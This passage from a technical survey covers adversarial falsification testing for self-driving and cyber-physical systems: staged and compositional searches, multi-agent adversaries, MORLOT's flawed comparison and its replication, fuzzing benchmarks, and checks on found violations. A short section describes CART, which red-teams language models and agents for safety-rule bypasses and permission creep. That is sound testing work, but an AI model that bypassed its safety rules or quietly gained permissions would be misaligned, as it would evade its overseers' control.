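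Multiplying the shares is correct only if the later stages start from runs that have been clean so far. Suppose 37 of 100 runs break the rule at the wall, and the same 37 would break it again at the intersection. The true share of clean runs is 63 per cent. If the later stage starts from all 100 end states, multiplying gives $0.63 \times 0.63$, or about 40 per cent.

Yalcinkaya and colleagues sampled the conditions of each stage without learning from earlier runs. Training an adversary for each stage adds a problem, because the best use of an early stage may be to set up a violation in a later one. For example, an adversary could slow the leading car so that the two cars reach the intersection only 5.5 metres apart. This breaks no rule, so an adversary rewarded only for violations in its own stage gets no reward for it. The tester can solve this by working backwards, first estimating the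 violation probability $v(s)$ for states at the start of the last stage, then using it as the final reward for the stage before. Those starting states have to include unusual ones, or the estimate will be poor for the states the earlier adversary may need to produce.

### Separating the perception component

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) divides the system under test itself. Its example is the emergency braking system of a car approaching a stationary car. Radar measures the distance up to 30 metres. Beyond that, the system relies on a camera and a neural network that classifies whether each image contains a car. An undivided search would have to cover the starting speed, the starting distance and every possible 1000 by 600 pixel image.

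Their method avoids most of those images:

1. Replace the network with a perfect classifier, and find which combinations of starting speed and distance lead to a collision.
2. Replace it with a classifier that is always wrong, and do the same again.
3. Keep the combinations that are safe with the perfect classifier but unsafe with the wrong one. These form the *region of uncertainty*, where the network's answers can decide whether the car crashes.
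4. Run the real network by itself on images that match this region, and look for misclassifications.
5. Put the network back, and simulate the whole system with the misclassified images. If there is no violation, revise the region and return to step 4.

A combination that leads to a collision even with perfect perception is already a violation, so it needs no image search. The image search also skips any combination that is safe even when the classifier is always wrong.

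For step 4, Dreossi and colleagues described each image by three numbers: the sideways position of the car ahead, its distance, and the brightness. They tested two widely used networks, AlexNet and Inception-v3, on 1,000 evenly spread combinations of these numbers. AlexNet tended to miss a car between the two lanes. They then fitted a simple function to each network's outputs, which showed where the misclassifications clustered.

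With AlexNet in the braking system, a start at 25 mph and 40 metres led to a collision, with a robustness of −24.60. Starts at 27 mph and 45 metres and at 31 mph and 56 metres also led to collisions. When the researchers moved the lead car sideways in the image so that AlexNet recognised it, these last two runs became safe, with robustness values of 9.09 and 12.41. This is good evidence that the misclassification caused the collisions. At 28 mph and 50 metres, however, the car stopped in time despite the misclassification. One of Inception-v3's errors also made no difference, because the lead car was only 4.88 metres away and the braking system uses radar at that distance.

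This method is grey-box because the tester does not need to see the network's weights but does have to know that the system contains a classifier, replace it with artificial versions, and run the real one separately. It would not work on a sealed program such as the version of ACAS X that Lee and colleagues tested.

The division also assumes that no pattern of classifications is worse than being wrong all the time. This assumption can fail if the classifier's answers change during a run. Suppose the braking system ignores its radar for one second whenever the classifier changes its answer. A classifier that is always right or always wrong never triggers this fault, so both simulations are safe and the search discards the starting point. A real network that alternates between "car" and "no car" could make the system ignore its radar until the collision. A tester can check for this by also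 using a classifier that switches its answer at random in the first two steps.

The method also misses violations that depend on something the three numbers leave out, such as rain or glare. It cannot rank violations by probability because the images have no disturbance model. Dreossi and colleagues did not compare it with an undivided search, so it isn't clear how many simulations it saves. In a second experiment, with a simulated car that had to brake for cows, they searched for misclassified images directly, without the two artificial classifiers. Most of the images they found led to collisions, but this result does not test the divided search.

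### Adversaries that train together

Modules that learn separately cannot learn to cooperate, so the pair modules in the left turn can miss collisions that require two other cars. *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, 2019) instead gives each surrounding car its own adversary and trains them all in the full scene.

Each adversary chooses actions for its own car from its own observations. During training, each also has a critic that receives the observations and actions of every car, including the tested one. An adversary can therefore learn that braking is useful only when another car is about to change lanes. Separate policies also avoid the many combinations of actions that a single adversary controlling several cars may have to choose from.

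The adversaries earn a *personal reward* for driving well, which means staying near the centre of the road and arriving quickly. They lose some of it if they drive badly, and this discourages them from simply ramming the tested car. They also earn an *adversarial reward* when the tested car fails. Wachi used three techniques to make this reward more informative:

- **Finding who contributed.** After a failure, the program reruns the scene with the tested car and one adversary at a time. An adversary that causes the failure alone counts as a contributor. The program then tries pairs of the remaining adversaries, and larger groups if the tester allows them.
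- **Spreading the reward over time.** Each contributor receives more reward for actions it took when it was close to the tested car.
- **Balancing the examples.** The program stores failures and successes separately, and trains on a fixed share of each. Otherwise, the few failures would be lost among the successes.

The experiment used a driving simulator in which all cars followed the same two-lane road. The tested car failed if it had an accident or arrived very late. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 runs in which it failed.

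| Training method | One adversary | Two adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Personal reward only | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| Adversarial reward added | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Reward also spread over time | 42.3 | 56.7 |
| Contributors also identified | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Examples also balanced | 78.1 | 84.5 |
| Adversarial reward only | 98.0 | 100.0 |

Adversaries without a personal reward caused the most failures, but they also failed themselves in about 98 per cent of runs, mostly by ramming the tested car. With all three techniques and a personal reward, the adversaries failed in only about 3 per cent of runs. In one example, an adversary made the tested car hit a rock without touching anything itself.

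Adding the adversarial reward alone barely helped, and spreading it over time made the largest difference. The effect of identifying contributors is less certain. With only one adversary, there are no other possible contributors, so this technique should change nothing, yet the failure rate rose from 42.3 to 65.6 per cent. This is most likely because results vary between training runs, and the paper reports no repeated runs that would show by how much. The increase from 56.7 to 69.2 per cent with two adversaries could therefore be due to chance.

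The tester identifies contributors by rerunning the scenario without the other cars. If it tries only single cars and pairs, it finds no contributors to a failure that needs three cars, and no adversary earns an adversarial reward for that failure. Trying larger groups quickly adds reruns, and more cars also mean more reruns. Four cars require up to 4 reruns for single cars and 6 for pairs, while twenty require up to 20 and 190. Removing a car also changes how the tested car drives, so an adversary that causes a failure alone in the rerun may have played no part in the original one.

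Compared with pair modules, joint training can find violations that need several cars, but every training run must simulate the full scene. The adversaries also learn to act alongside particular partners, so adding a car may require retraining them, whereas a pair module for a similar car can be reused unchanged. The personal reward makes the driving look reasonable, but it is not a disturbance model, so the failure rate of 84.5 per cent cannot be converted into a violation probability.

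### Reusing a trained adversary

Developers change their systems often, and a new search after each change is slow. Replaying a recorded violation is quick, but it may stop working after a small change because its disturbances are fixed, whereas a trained adversary can respond to what the system now does. Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, ask when such an adversary still works from a new starting point or on a changed system. Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems using Reinforcement Learning*, propose using such adversaries in the short tests that developers run before accepting each software change.

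They write both the requirement and the limits on the adversary in signal temporal logic, and rank the limits by priority. For example, an adversary driving ahead of the tested car may have to obey the speed limit and stop at red lights. If the adversary obeys every limit, its reward at the end of the run is the negative of the requirement's robustness, so a worse violation of the requirement earns more. If it breaks any, it receives a penalty for the most important limit it broke and for every limit of equal or lower priority.

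Suppose robustness always lies between −10 and 10, and there are three limits. The penalty is 10 for breaking only the least important limit and 30 for breaking the most important one, even if the adversary obeys the other two. The adversary therefore cannot make up for breaking an important limit by obeying minor ones. The formula in the 2023 paper has a sign error that would turn these penalties into rewards, but the accompanying proof makes clear that penalties were intended.

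#### A new starting point

Because the adversary earns reward only at the end of a run, the value of a starting state is the final reward discounted over $T$ steps. Suppose that the adversary has found a violation that breaks the requirement by an amount $b$. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the estimated values of the old and new starting states, and let $\alpha$ be the largest error in any estimate. According to Qin and colleagues, the adversary can then break the requirement from the new start by at least

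$$b - \frac{\Delta + 2\alpha}{\gamma^T}.$$

If this number is positive, the new run is also a violation. The proof also requires the difference in value to be small enough to rule out broken limits.

Discounting makes the guarantee sensitive to errors in the estimated values. For example, if a violation of 2 metres occurs after 100 steps, and two starting states have equal estimated values with a possible error of 0.01, the guaranteed violation shrinks by about 5 centimetres with $\gamma = 0.99$ but by 3.4 metres with $\gamma = 0.95$. The second reduction is larger than the violation itself, so nothing is guaranteed.

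The proof also establishes only that a violation exists from the new start, which is slightly weaker than the stated result. An adversary with nearly correct values may still choose the wrong actions and miss the violation. In practice, the tester doesn't know $\alpha$ for a neural network. The values are still useful for choosing which new starting points to simulate first.

#### A changed system

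The condition for a changed system is stricter. The old and new simulations must be able to match each other step by step under the same actions, with their states and all the quantities in the requirement staying within $\epsilon$ of each other. This relation is called an *approximate bisimulation*. If $\epsilon$ is smaller than $b$, the violation carries over to the new system. For example, if the old run broke a distance rule by 2 metres and the distance in the new run stays within 1 metre of the old one, the new run also breaks the rule.

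A black-box tester can rarely prove that two versions stay this close, and a change meant to fix a fault should make them diverge. The proof also assumes that the adversary takes the same actions in both versions. An adversary that sees a slightly different state may choose a different action, and the two runs could then diverge.

#### How well reuse worked

Qin and colleagues first tested reusing a trained adversary in a simple chase on a grid. The tested program moves away from the adversary, which wins if it gets close enough within a time limit. They trained the adversary on a 4 × 4 grid against a program that moved two cells at a time, then used it without further training after changing the grid or the program's speed.

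| Grid | Cells per move | Trained adversary's success | Random adversary's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 (as trained) | 2 | 67.9% | 2.9% |
| 5 × 5 | 2 | 70.3% | 1.0% |
| 10 × 10 | 2 | 9.3% | 0.3% |
| 4 × 4 | 1 | 67.9% | 7.1% |
| 4 × 4 | 3 or 4 | 72.5% | 2.9% |

The adversary still performed well after small changes, but it lost most of its success rate on the largest grid. Qin and colleagues count the 10 × 10 result as a success because the random adversary did much worse. That is a low standard, since random adversaries averaged a success rate of only about 10 per cent even on the original grid. Comparison with a newly trained adversary would be better because it would show how many violations the reused one missed.

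They also tested the condition on starting points with an adversary trained on a 10 × 10 grid. Of the new starts whose value was within 1 of a known violation's, 97.4 per cent led to violations, and all of those within 0.01 did. The trend fits the theory, but the researchers did not report the success rate over all starts, so it is hard to tell how much similar values helped. When they divided each cell into a 3 × 3 grid to change how the program moved, the adversary succeeded from 89 per cent of starts, compared with 78 per cent for a 5 × 5 division.

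In the 2019 driving experiments, one adversary learned to make a following car collide with it in about 55 per cent of runs. Another changed lanes in front of the tested car and caused a collision in 71 per cent of runs after two and a half hours of training, and in 76 per cent after nine and a half. Both also caused collisions from some nearby starting points. These experiments did not change the tested car's software, so the evidence for reuse on a new version comes from the grid experiments.

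A reused adversary is most useful as a quick check for old faults. Because it learned to exploit the earlier version, it may never try the disturbances that would expose a new fault, so a full search, perhaps overnight, is still necessary.

### Choosing how to divide

| Structure of the test problem | Suitable approach | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| One surrounding vehicle is usually enough to cause a violation | One module per vehicle | Other vehicles rarely change the outcome |
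| Long runs pass through separate phases | One search per stage | The requirement is memoryless and the saved state is complete |
| One replaceable component has a very large input | A separate search of that component | Its best and worst versions bracket its real behaviour |
| Violations need several vehicles to act together | Adversaries trained jointly | The tester can afford full-scene training |
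| Several requirements can fail in different ways | One module per requirement, as in the next section | The modules' outputs can be combined |
| The system changes slightly and often | A reused adversary | The new version behaves much like the old one |

A tester can combine these approaches, for example by dividing a drive into stages and then using one module per vehicle at the intersection. Each division adds a condition to check.

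It is better not to divide the search when runs are short, disturbances are few, or a simple search already finds enough violations, as uniform sampling may in the left turn. Division is also unsuitable when the simulator cannot restore the hidden memory that links the parts, or when the tester wants to examine how the parts interact.

If the choice is unclear, the tester can start with a small undivided search and repeat each violation with one part removed or reset. If most violations still occur with only one other car present, dividing by vehicle is reasonable. If they disappear, interaction between the cars probably causes them, and a search with separate modules would probably miss them.

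## Dividing the search by requirement, and how learned search compares with random testing

A driving system must satisfy several requirements at once, such as staying in its lane, avoiding other vehicles and pedestrians, and obeying traffic lights. A tester can combine these requirements into one score for a single adversary, or learn a module for each requirement and choose which module to follow. Dividing the search this way avoids a fault in combined scores, but when researchers repeated the best-known experiment with this method, it did no better than random testing.

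### How one requirement hides another

Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, give the example of a car that must be travelling faster than 20 km/h whenever its engine runs above 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). At any moment, either the engine must be at or below 4,000 rpm or the speed must be above 20 km/h, so the robustness at that moment is

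$$\max(4000 - \text{rpm},\; \text{speed} - 20).$$

To break the requirement, a search needs a moment when the engine is fast and the car is slow.

| Engine (rpm) | Speed (km/h) | Engine margin | Speed margin | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 60 | 1,000 | 40 | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 21 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 3,970 | 60 | 30 | 40 | 40 |

Slowing the car from 60 to 21 km/h brings it much closer to a violation, but the score stays at 1,000. At 60 km/h, the speed margin affects the score only above 3,960 rpm. If the tester measured engine speed in revolutions per hour instead, the engine margin would be 60 times larger, and the car's speed would matter only within 0.7 rpm of the limit.

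Joining requirements with "and" has the opposite effect, because robustness is then the smallest margin. Suppose the engine must stay below 4,500 rpm and the speed below 120 km/h. At 60 km/h, the score is 60 whether the engine runs at 3,000 or 4,400 rpm, so the search gets no signal that 4,400 rpm is closer to the limit. Zhang and his co-authors point out that replacing the maximum and minimum with sums and products doesn't solve the problem.

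### Choosing a requirement with a bandit

They solve this by leaving the margins separate and letting the search learn which one to pursue. This is a *multi-armed bandit* problem, like that of a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts. The gambler has to try different machines to find the good ones, but every try on a poor machine costs money.

The bandit method treats each part of the requirement as a slot machine. The search picks one part, and an ordinary optimiser proposes disturbances that should lower the robustness of that part alone. To choose the next part, the search can use the *ε-greedy* rule, which usually picks the part with the best record and occasionally picks one at random. It can also use a formula that gives a bonus to parts with few trials, as the tree search for ACAS X did for seeds.

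The reward is the *hill-climbing gain*, which measures how far the optimiser has lowered a part's robustness relative to that part's earlier values. If the search divides each fall by the highest value so far, a fall in the engine margin from 1,000 to 500 gives a reward of 0.5, as does a fall in the speed margin from 40 to 20. Changing the units scales both numbers in the division equally, so the reward stays the same.

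The search can violate a requirement whose two parts are joined by "and" by breaking either part, but if they are joined by "or", it has to break both at the same moment. For the "or" case, Zhang and colleagues define a robustness measure that covers only selected moments of a run. This case matters more in practice because most industrial requirements have the form "some event must trigger a countermeasure", which is logically an "or".

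They report that changing the units had almost no effect on their method. The method also did better than Breach, an established falsification tool, on earlier benchmarks where scale was not much of a problem. However, the bandit learns only which part to pursue, and the optimiser still has to propose whole disturbance sequences.

### MORLOT: one table per requirement

Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022), in *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems*, choose a requirement at every time step and use reinforcement learning to pick the disturbances. Their method, MORLOT, has a separate table of $Q$ values for each requirement. At each step, it does the following:

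1. It finds the requirement with the highest reward at the previous step, ignoring those it has already broken.
2. It looks up the best disturbance in that requirement's table, or sometimes picks one at random.
3. It applies the disturbance and calculates a separate reward for every requirement.
4. It updates every table with that requirement's reward.

When a run breaks a requirement, MORLOT saves the run and stops searching for violations of that requirement. This is meant to use time better than six separate searches, which would waste a sixth of the time on each requirement that the system never breaks. Every simulated step also trains all six tables.

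The system under test was TransFuser, a neural network that drives using a front camera and a laser scanner. At the time, it was the highest-ranked publicly available driver on the leaderboard of CARLA, a detailed driving simulator. TransFuser drove on a straight road, a left turn and a right turn, with one car ahead and one pedestrian nearby. It had to stay in its lane, avoid the car ahead, the pedestrian and fixed objects such as signs, reach its destination in time, and obey traffic lights.

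MORLOT had 17 actions. One did nothing, and the others made small changes to the other car's throttle or steering, the pedestrian's speed or direction, the weather, the fog or the light. For the traffic-light requirement, a reward was given only for a violation. For the other requirements, the reward was 1,000,000 for a violation and otherwise the inverse of a distance.

The baselines were random testing and two evolutionary methods, MOSA and FITEST, which mutate and recombine whole sequences of up to 2,500 actions. Each method had ten four-hour runs on each road. The averages below are calculated from the published counts.

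| Road | Random | MOSA | FITEST | MORLOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Left turn | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| Right turn | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

*Average number of the six requirements broken in four hours*

MORLOT's lead was statistically significant on every road. Much of it came from collisions with the car ahead, which MORLOT caused in 22 of its 30 four-hour runs, while the other three methods caused none in 90 runs. Ul Haq and colleagues concluded that only MORLOT could control the car ahead well enough to cause a collision.

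The experiment left out other reinforcement-learning testers because they target one requirement at a time, so it could not show whether six tables were better than one undivided learner.

### The replication

Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, found a different explanation in the published code. A setting determined how random testing detected collisions. By default, it counted a collision only if the calculated distance between two objects fell to zero. The alternative also used the simulator's collision sensors.

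In most collisions the sensors detected, the calculated distance stayed slightly above zero, so the default setting missed them. MORLOT did not have this problem, because its code set the distance to the threshold value whenever a sensor detected a collision.

Giamattei and his co-authors ran MORLOT and both versions of random testing 20 times on each road, again for four hours each time.

| Road | MORLOT | Random, distances only | Random, with sensors |
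|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 1.70 | 6.20 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 5.50 | 15.35 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 1.10 | 5.30 |

*Average number of violations in four hours*

Using distances only, they reproduced the original result, including the absence of collisions with the car ahead. With the sensors on, random testing caused an average of 9.2 such collisions on the left turn, and MORLOT caused 9.6. The two methods no longer differed significantly in how many requirements they broke or how quickly. Twenty repetitions cannot rule out a small difference, but the large advantage in the original paper came from how the experiment measured collisions.

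MOSA and FITEST had also found no collisions with the car ahead, so the same problem may have affected them, but the replication did not rerun them.

### Why the tables learned so little

A $Q$-table is useful only if the same states recur. Ul Haq and colleagues describe a coarse state for MORLOT, with positions on a grid and speeds rounded to one decimal place. But Giamattei and colleagues found that MORLOT's code combined the unrounded values of all 19 state variables into one label. The table gained rows almost as fast as the simulation took steps, so MORLOT rarely encountered a state it had already learned anything about.

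There was also little time to learn. Ul Haq and colleagues report about five minutes per simulation, which allows only about 50 in four hours.

The rule for choosing a requirement caused further trouble because it compared rewards with different typical sizes:

| Requirement | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Avoid the car ahead | 12.1 |
| Avoid the pedestrian | 9.0 |
| Avoid fixed objects | 6.8 |
| Stay in lane | 1.7 |
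| Reach the destination | 0.8 |

MORLOT usually found violations of the easy requirements first. Of those that remained, the requirement to avoid fixed objects tended to have the highest reward, so MORLOT spent the rest of its time on it. No method in either study made TransFuser hit a fixed object.

This is the scale problem again. Separate tables avoid a combined score, but choosing between them still means comparing the requirements. The bandit's reward would probably have worked better here, because it measures progress and MORLOT was making none.

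Two of the rewards were also inherently poor training signals. The destination reward is highest at the start and falls as the car advances, almost regardless of what the adversary does, and the traffic-light reward is sparse.

### What a neural network added

Giamattei and colleagues then tested whether a better learner could beat random testing. They replaced the tables with a deep Q-network and kept only the requirement to avoid the car ahead. They compared the network with a single $Q$-table and with random testing, using the same four-hour budget and 20 repetitions.

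The table did no better than random testing even with one requirement. The network caused about twice as many collisions as either the table or random testing on the straight road and the right turn, but significantly fewer on the left turn. The four hours included training, and for about the first 50 minutes the network did no better than random testing because it was still choosing many of its actions at random.

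On the left turn, the network was rewarded for closeness, so it learned to keep the car in front near TransFuser, but this seldom caused a collision. Random testing mostly drove that car straight on, since only four of the 17 actions affected its steering or throttle, and these often cancelled out. The car then hit an obstacle at the start of the bend and stopped with its tail in TransFuser's lane, and TransFuser drove into it.

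The collisions on the other roads were similar. The network learned to drive the car ahead into obstacles on the right, where the car again blocked part of the lane. TransFuser's failure to avoid a partly blocked lane is a serious fault, but a search that finds twice as many of these collisions has not found twice as many faults.

The extension shows that a learned adversary can beat random testing within a realistic budget, but it does not show that dividing the search by requirement helps. Showing this would require comparing several networks, one per requirement, with a single network trained on a combined score.

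### Violations per run and per hour

Some comparisons give every method the same number of runs and others the same amount of time, and this choice can change which method performs best.

Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, trained a soft actor-critic adversary to drive a car in front of several others and make them crash while staying safe itself. The other cars used adaptive cruise control, with automatic lane changes where there was more than one lane. The baseline, the cross-entropy method, searched within a fixed template for the adversary's behaviour.

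The table gives averages over four repetitions. The last column follows from the other two.

| Scenario | Method | Violations per 1,000 runs | Seconds per run | Violations per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lane | Cross-entropy | 528 | 3.6 | 528 |
| One lane | Soft actor-critic | 104 | 7.3 | 51 |
| Several lanes | Cross-entropy | 118 | 2.2 | 193 |
| Several lanes | Soft actor-critic | 155 | 7.2 | 77 |

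Chang and colleagues describe their adversary as more sample-efficient than cross-entropy on the multi-lane road, where it found 31 per cent more violations per run. However, cross-entropy found 2.5 times as many per hour. The paper does not report how many runs the adversary needed for training, and it has no random baseline.

The learned adversary may still be worth using on the multi-lane road, because its crashes had a higher average risk score (0.40 compared with 0.23). The evidence is weaker for the paper's claim that the adversary's crashes were more realistic. Its driving was closer to normal on average, but in both scenarios the difference was smaller than the standard deviations.

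Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead gave each method 12 hours when comparing random testing with five *fuzzers*, programs that generate large numbers of test inputs, often by altering earlier ones. These fuzzers choose only the starting conditions of a run, so the results concern guided search in general, not adversaries that act at every step.

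The systems under test were trained agents, including one that drives an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar) and one that drives in CARLA. Kang and his co-authors counted a crash only if a second, more reliable agent could complete the same task, which excludes impossible tests. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

| Method | MountainCar: tests | MountainCar: crashes | CARLA: crashes | CARLA: types of crash |
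|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 626,885 | 5,731 | 157 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 446,376 | 5,861 | 291 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 453,012 | 5,455 | 195 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 247,001 | 1,210 | 188 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 86,480 | 1,045 | 140 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 86,868 | 1,048 | 77 | 8.4 |

On MountainCar, CureFuzz caused a crash in 1.21 per cent of its tests, compared with 0.91 per cent for random testing, so it would find more crashes in the same number of tests. But random testing ran seven times as many tests in the time available and found more than five times as many crashes. Part of the reason is that CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz discard starting points so quickly that they ran out within four hours.

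Random testing also came second in a walking-robot simulation, finding 8,026 crashes against MDPFuzz's 11,945. On CARLA it came fourth of six. Each CARLA test takes about 18 seconds, so the time a fuzzer spends choosing a test matters much less, and random testing ran at most 25 per cent more tests than any of the others. Guidance is therefore more likely to be worth the extra time when the simulator is slow.

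### Many crashes or many kinds

The last column of the table gives the number of groups of crashes with similar trajectories. MDPFuzz found the most crashes on CARLA, but they fell into only two groups. Random testing found about half as many crashes, in about six groups, and G-Model, which generates tests with a diffusion model, found about ten groups.

Kang and colleagues count two crashes as different if their starting conditions or trajectories differ. Two nearly identical crashes can therefore both add to a method's total, so the number of trajectory groups better indicates how many faults the method has found. This number is still not an exact count, because it depends on how the program groups the trajectories.

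The fuzzers also found crashes from almost entirely different starting points. A tester may therefore learn more by splitting the time between two methods than by using only the better one.

### Using what the tester already knows

A search can also do better than random testing without learning. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argue that reward is a poor guide when the system under test is already good. In a common task where an agent balances a pole on a cart, every successful run earns the same reward, so the reward cannot be used to identify which run came closest to failure.

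Their method, PRT, instead starts with the tester's view of what makes a task hard, such as a higher initial speed for the pole or more traffic for a car. It tries those hard settings early and spreads later tests over the gaps between earlier ones. If one setting ranges from 0 to 1 and the tests so far used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the next test uses a value at or near 1, because 1 is 0.3 from the nearest earlier test. The middle of the widest gap, 0.5, is only 0.2 from its neighbours.

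Lin and colleagues report that PRT reduced testing effort by more than half compared with random testing. It was also among the fastest methods for finding a first failure in a comparison that included fuzzing, evolutionary search and generative models.

PRT had information that ordinary random testing lacks. A tester could separate the value of the search from the value of that information by also running random tests that favour the same difficult settings. The same comparison applies to learned adversaries, since their designers often build knowledge of likely failures into the reward.

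### Adaptive tests of language models

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tests language models and agents, using a bandit to choose between risk categories. These include attempts to bypass a model's safety rules and an agent gradually gaining permissions it should not have. One language model writes a test, the system under test responds, and another language model scores the result.

After covering the categories broadly, CART uses *Thompson sampling* to decide what to test next. In general, this method keeps a range of plausible values for each option, draws one value at random from each range, and picks the option with the highest draw. An option with few trials has a wide range, so it still gets chosen sometimes.

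CART had a higher failure rate and average risk score than a fixed set of prompts for every system with an available baseline. But CART also rewrites the prompts, for example by changing the role, the language or the surrounding context, so this comparison cannot show whether the gain came from choosing categories well or from rewriting. Comparing CART with a version that rewrites prompts from randomly chosen categories would isolate the effect of category choice.

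The researchers warn that CART's failure rates, like any adversary's success rate, do not measure how often failures happen in real use. They also found that the failures CART found depended on which models wrote and scored the tests. A fair comparison should therefore use the same scoring model for every method.

### How to run a fair comparison

**Every method should be scored with the same violation check.** The simplest way is to save every run and check them all with one program, without using information about which method produced them. Replaying a few known collisions through each method's code before the experiment also helps, and would have exposed the problem in the MORLOT study. A result of zero for every baseline is a good reason to look for such a problem.

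**Include training in the budget.** Suppose an adversary trains for $C$ runs and then causes violations at rate $p$, while the baseline causes them at a lower rate $q$ from the start. If the tester doesn't count violations from training, the adversary comes out ahead only when the total number of runs exceeds

$$\frac{C\,p}{p - q}.$$

At the rates Chang and colleagues report for several lanes, 0.155 for the adversary and 0.118 for cross-entropy, the adversary needs a total of about 4.2 times its training runs to catch up with cross-entropy. An adversary trained for 10,000 runs would need about 42,000 in total. If both methods had the same number of hours instead, it would never catch up, because it finds fewer violations per hour even after training.

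Violations found during training are real, so the tester can count them. The simplest approach is to start timing every method at the same time and plot violations against both runs and hours. The plots show which method is best for a given budget, which should also include time spent tuning a method's settings.

Experiments comparing learned search with random testing should be repeated with different seeds. On CARLA, MDPFuzz found 85 per cent more crashes than random testing on average, but its results varied so much that the difference is only about 1.9 standard errors. Five repetitions were too few to establish that MDPFuzz finds more crashes on CARLA alone. The paper's overall ranking is more reliable because it also uses results from the other two simulators.

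The tester should group violations of the same kind, count each group once, and report both the number of groups and the total number of violations. The tester should also fix the grouping rules before the experiment, since a looser rule can make a repetitive method look varied.

A comparison between a search method and random testing should include a system that rarely fails, because using only weak systems will understate the value of a good search. The agents that Kang and colleagues tested failed in between 1.1 and 7.2 per cent of random runs, often enough for random testing to find many failures. In the ACAS X study, by contrast, tree search found failures where random runs found none.

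**Test the division separately from the learning.** For the six requirements in the MORLOT study, a tester could compare these five methods:

| Method | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Random testing | Whether any learning is worthwhile |
| One network with a combined score | Whether dividing the search helps |
| Six networks, following the one with the highest reward | How well MORLOT's rule works with a better learner |
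| Six networks, following one at random | Whether the rule for choosing matters |
| Six separate searches with a sixth of the time each | Whether sharing runs between requirements helps |

All five should have the same actions and information about the simulation, and the networks should be similar in total size. With 20 repetitions of four hours on each of three roads, the experiment would take 1,200 hours of computing, compared with 720 for the replication.

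## Judging the violations that are found

A search returns runs in which the simulator recorded a violation. Some violations reveal dangerous faults in the system under test, but others are crashes no driver could have prevented, events that almost never happen on real roads, or results of simulator errors. A tester can tell them apart with six checks, most of which rerun the simulation with something changed.

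*Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Corso and Kochenderfer, describes a violation that this section uses as its running example. A self-driving car approaches a left turn at 9 m/s, 15 metres from the centre of the intersection. Another car approaches at 20 m/s from 29 metres away. If nothing disturbs the other car, the self-driving car waits for it to pass. But if the other car switches on its turn signal in the first time step and still drives straight, the self-driving car predicts that it will turn and pulls out too early, and the two collide.

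### Replay the run

The tester first repeats the run with the same starting state, disturbances and random seeds. If the violation does not recur, something outside the tester's control affected the original run, such as the order in which parallel parts of the simulator finished. The violation may still be real, but the tester has to repeat the run many times and report how often it recurs. If it recurs in all of 20 repeats, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true recurrence rate is at least 86 per cent. Checking the requirement with a separate program is also worthwhile at this point, since a faulty collision check produced the misleading result in the MORLOT study.

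A harder test keeps only the disturbances that seem to matter and draws the rest from the disturbance model. Corso and Kochenderfer ran this test 500 times, keeping only the false signal, and 99.4 per cent of the runs ended in a collision. The collision therefore does not depend on a precise combination of other disturbances.

### Ask whether the system could have avoided it

An adversary can sometimes force a crash that no driving program could prevent. To check for this, the tester can go back to a few seconds before the collision and let a different driving program take over, or try many combinations of braking and steering. One safe outcome proves that the crash was avoidable. If every attempt fails, an untried manoeuvre might still have prevented it. Kang and his co-authors used a second agent in this way to exclude impossible tests.

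For the false signal, the undisturbed run already provides the proof. The self-driving car stayed safe in that run by waiting, and the signal does not change how the other car moves.

The self-driving car seems to have had enough information to know that it should wait. The signal was a reason to go, but the other car was travelling at 20 m/s and not braking. To slow to a turning speed of, say, 7 m/s within 29 metres, it would have had to brake at about 6 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop. A program that compared the signal with the car's speed would therefore have waited.

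### Ask whether the disturbances are likely enough to matter

The probability of one exact run is a poor guide to how likely a violation is, because every long run is improbable. With the left-turn figures, 1,000 steps without a disturbance have a probability of about 3 in 100 billion. The combined probability of all the runs that share the important disturbances is a better measure. A false signal in the first step has a probability of 0.001, and 99.4 per cent of such runs end in a collision, so this violation happens in about one in 1,000 approaches from this starting position.

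The 0.001 probability of a false signal is invented, like the other disturbance probabilities in this simulation. A tester can instead ask how rare false signals would have to be for the collision not to matter. Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars meets this situation a million times a year. At 0.001, about 1,000 collisions would result. The expected number would fall below one only if fewer than about one driver in a million signaled falsely at that moment. Forgotten turn signals are surely more common than that, so the violation matters even if 0.001 is a hundred times too high.

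### Group near-duplicates

The 497 collisions among the 500 runs with a false signal differ in detail but are one finding. A tester can group runs by the vehicles' paths, by the disturbances, or by the tested car's decision that led to the violation, and these groupings will not always match.

In another starting position from the same study, the other car is 43 metres away and travelling at 29 m/s. Either a false signal or sudden hard braking can then lead the self-driving car to turn too early. These collisions would fall into two groups if sorted by disturbance but only one if sorted by decision, because in both cases the self-driving car wrongly expected the other car to leave it room. Grouping by decision is usually more useful to the people repairing the system, and the tester can often do it without looking inside the system, because the recording shows when the car pulls out.

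### Shorten the run

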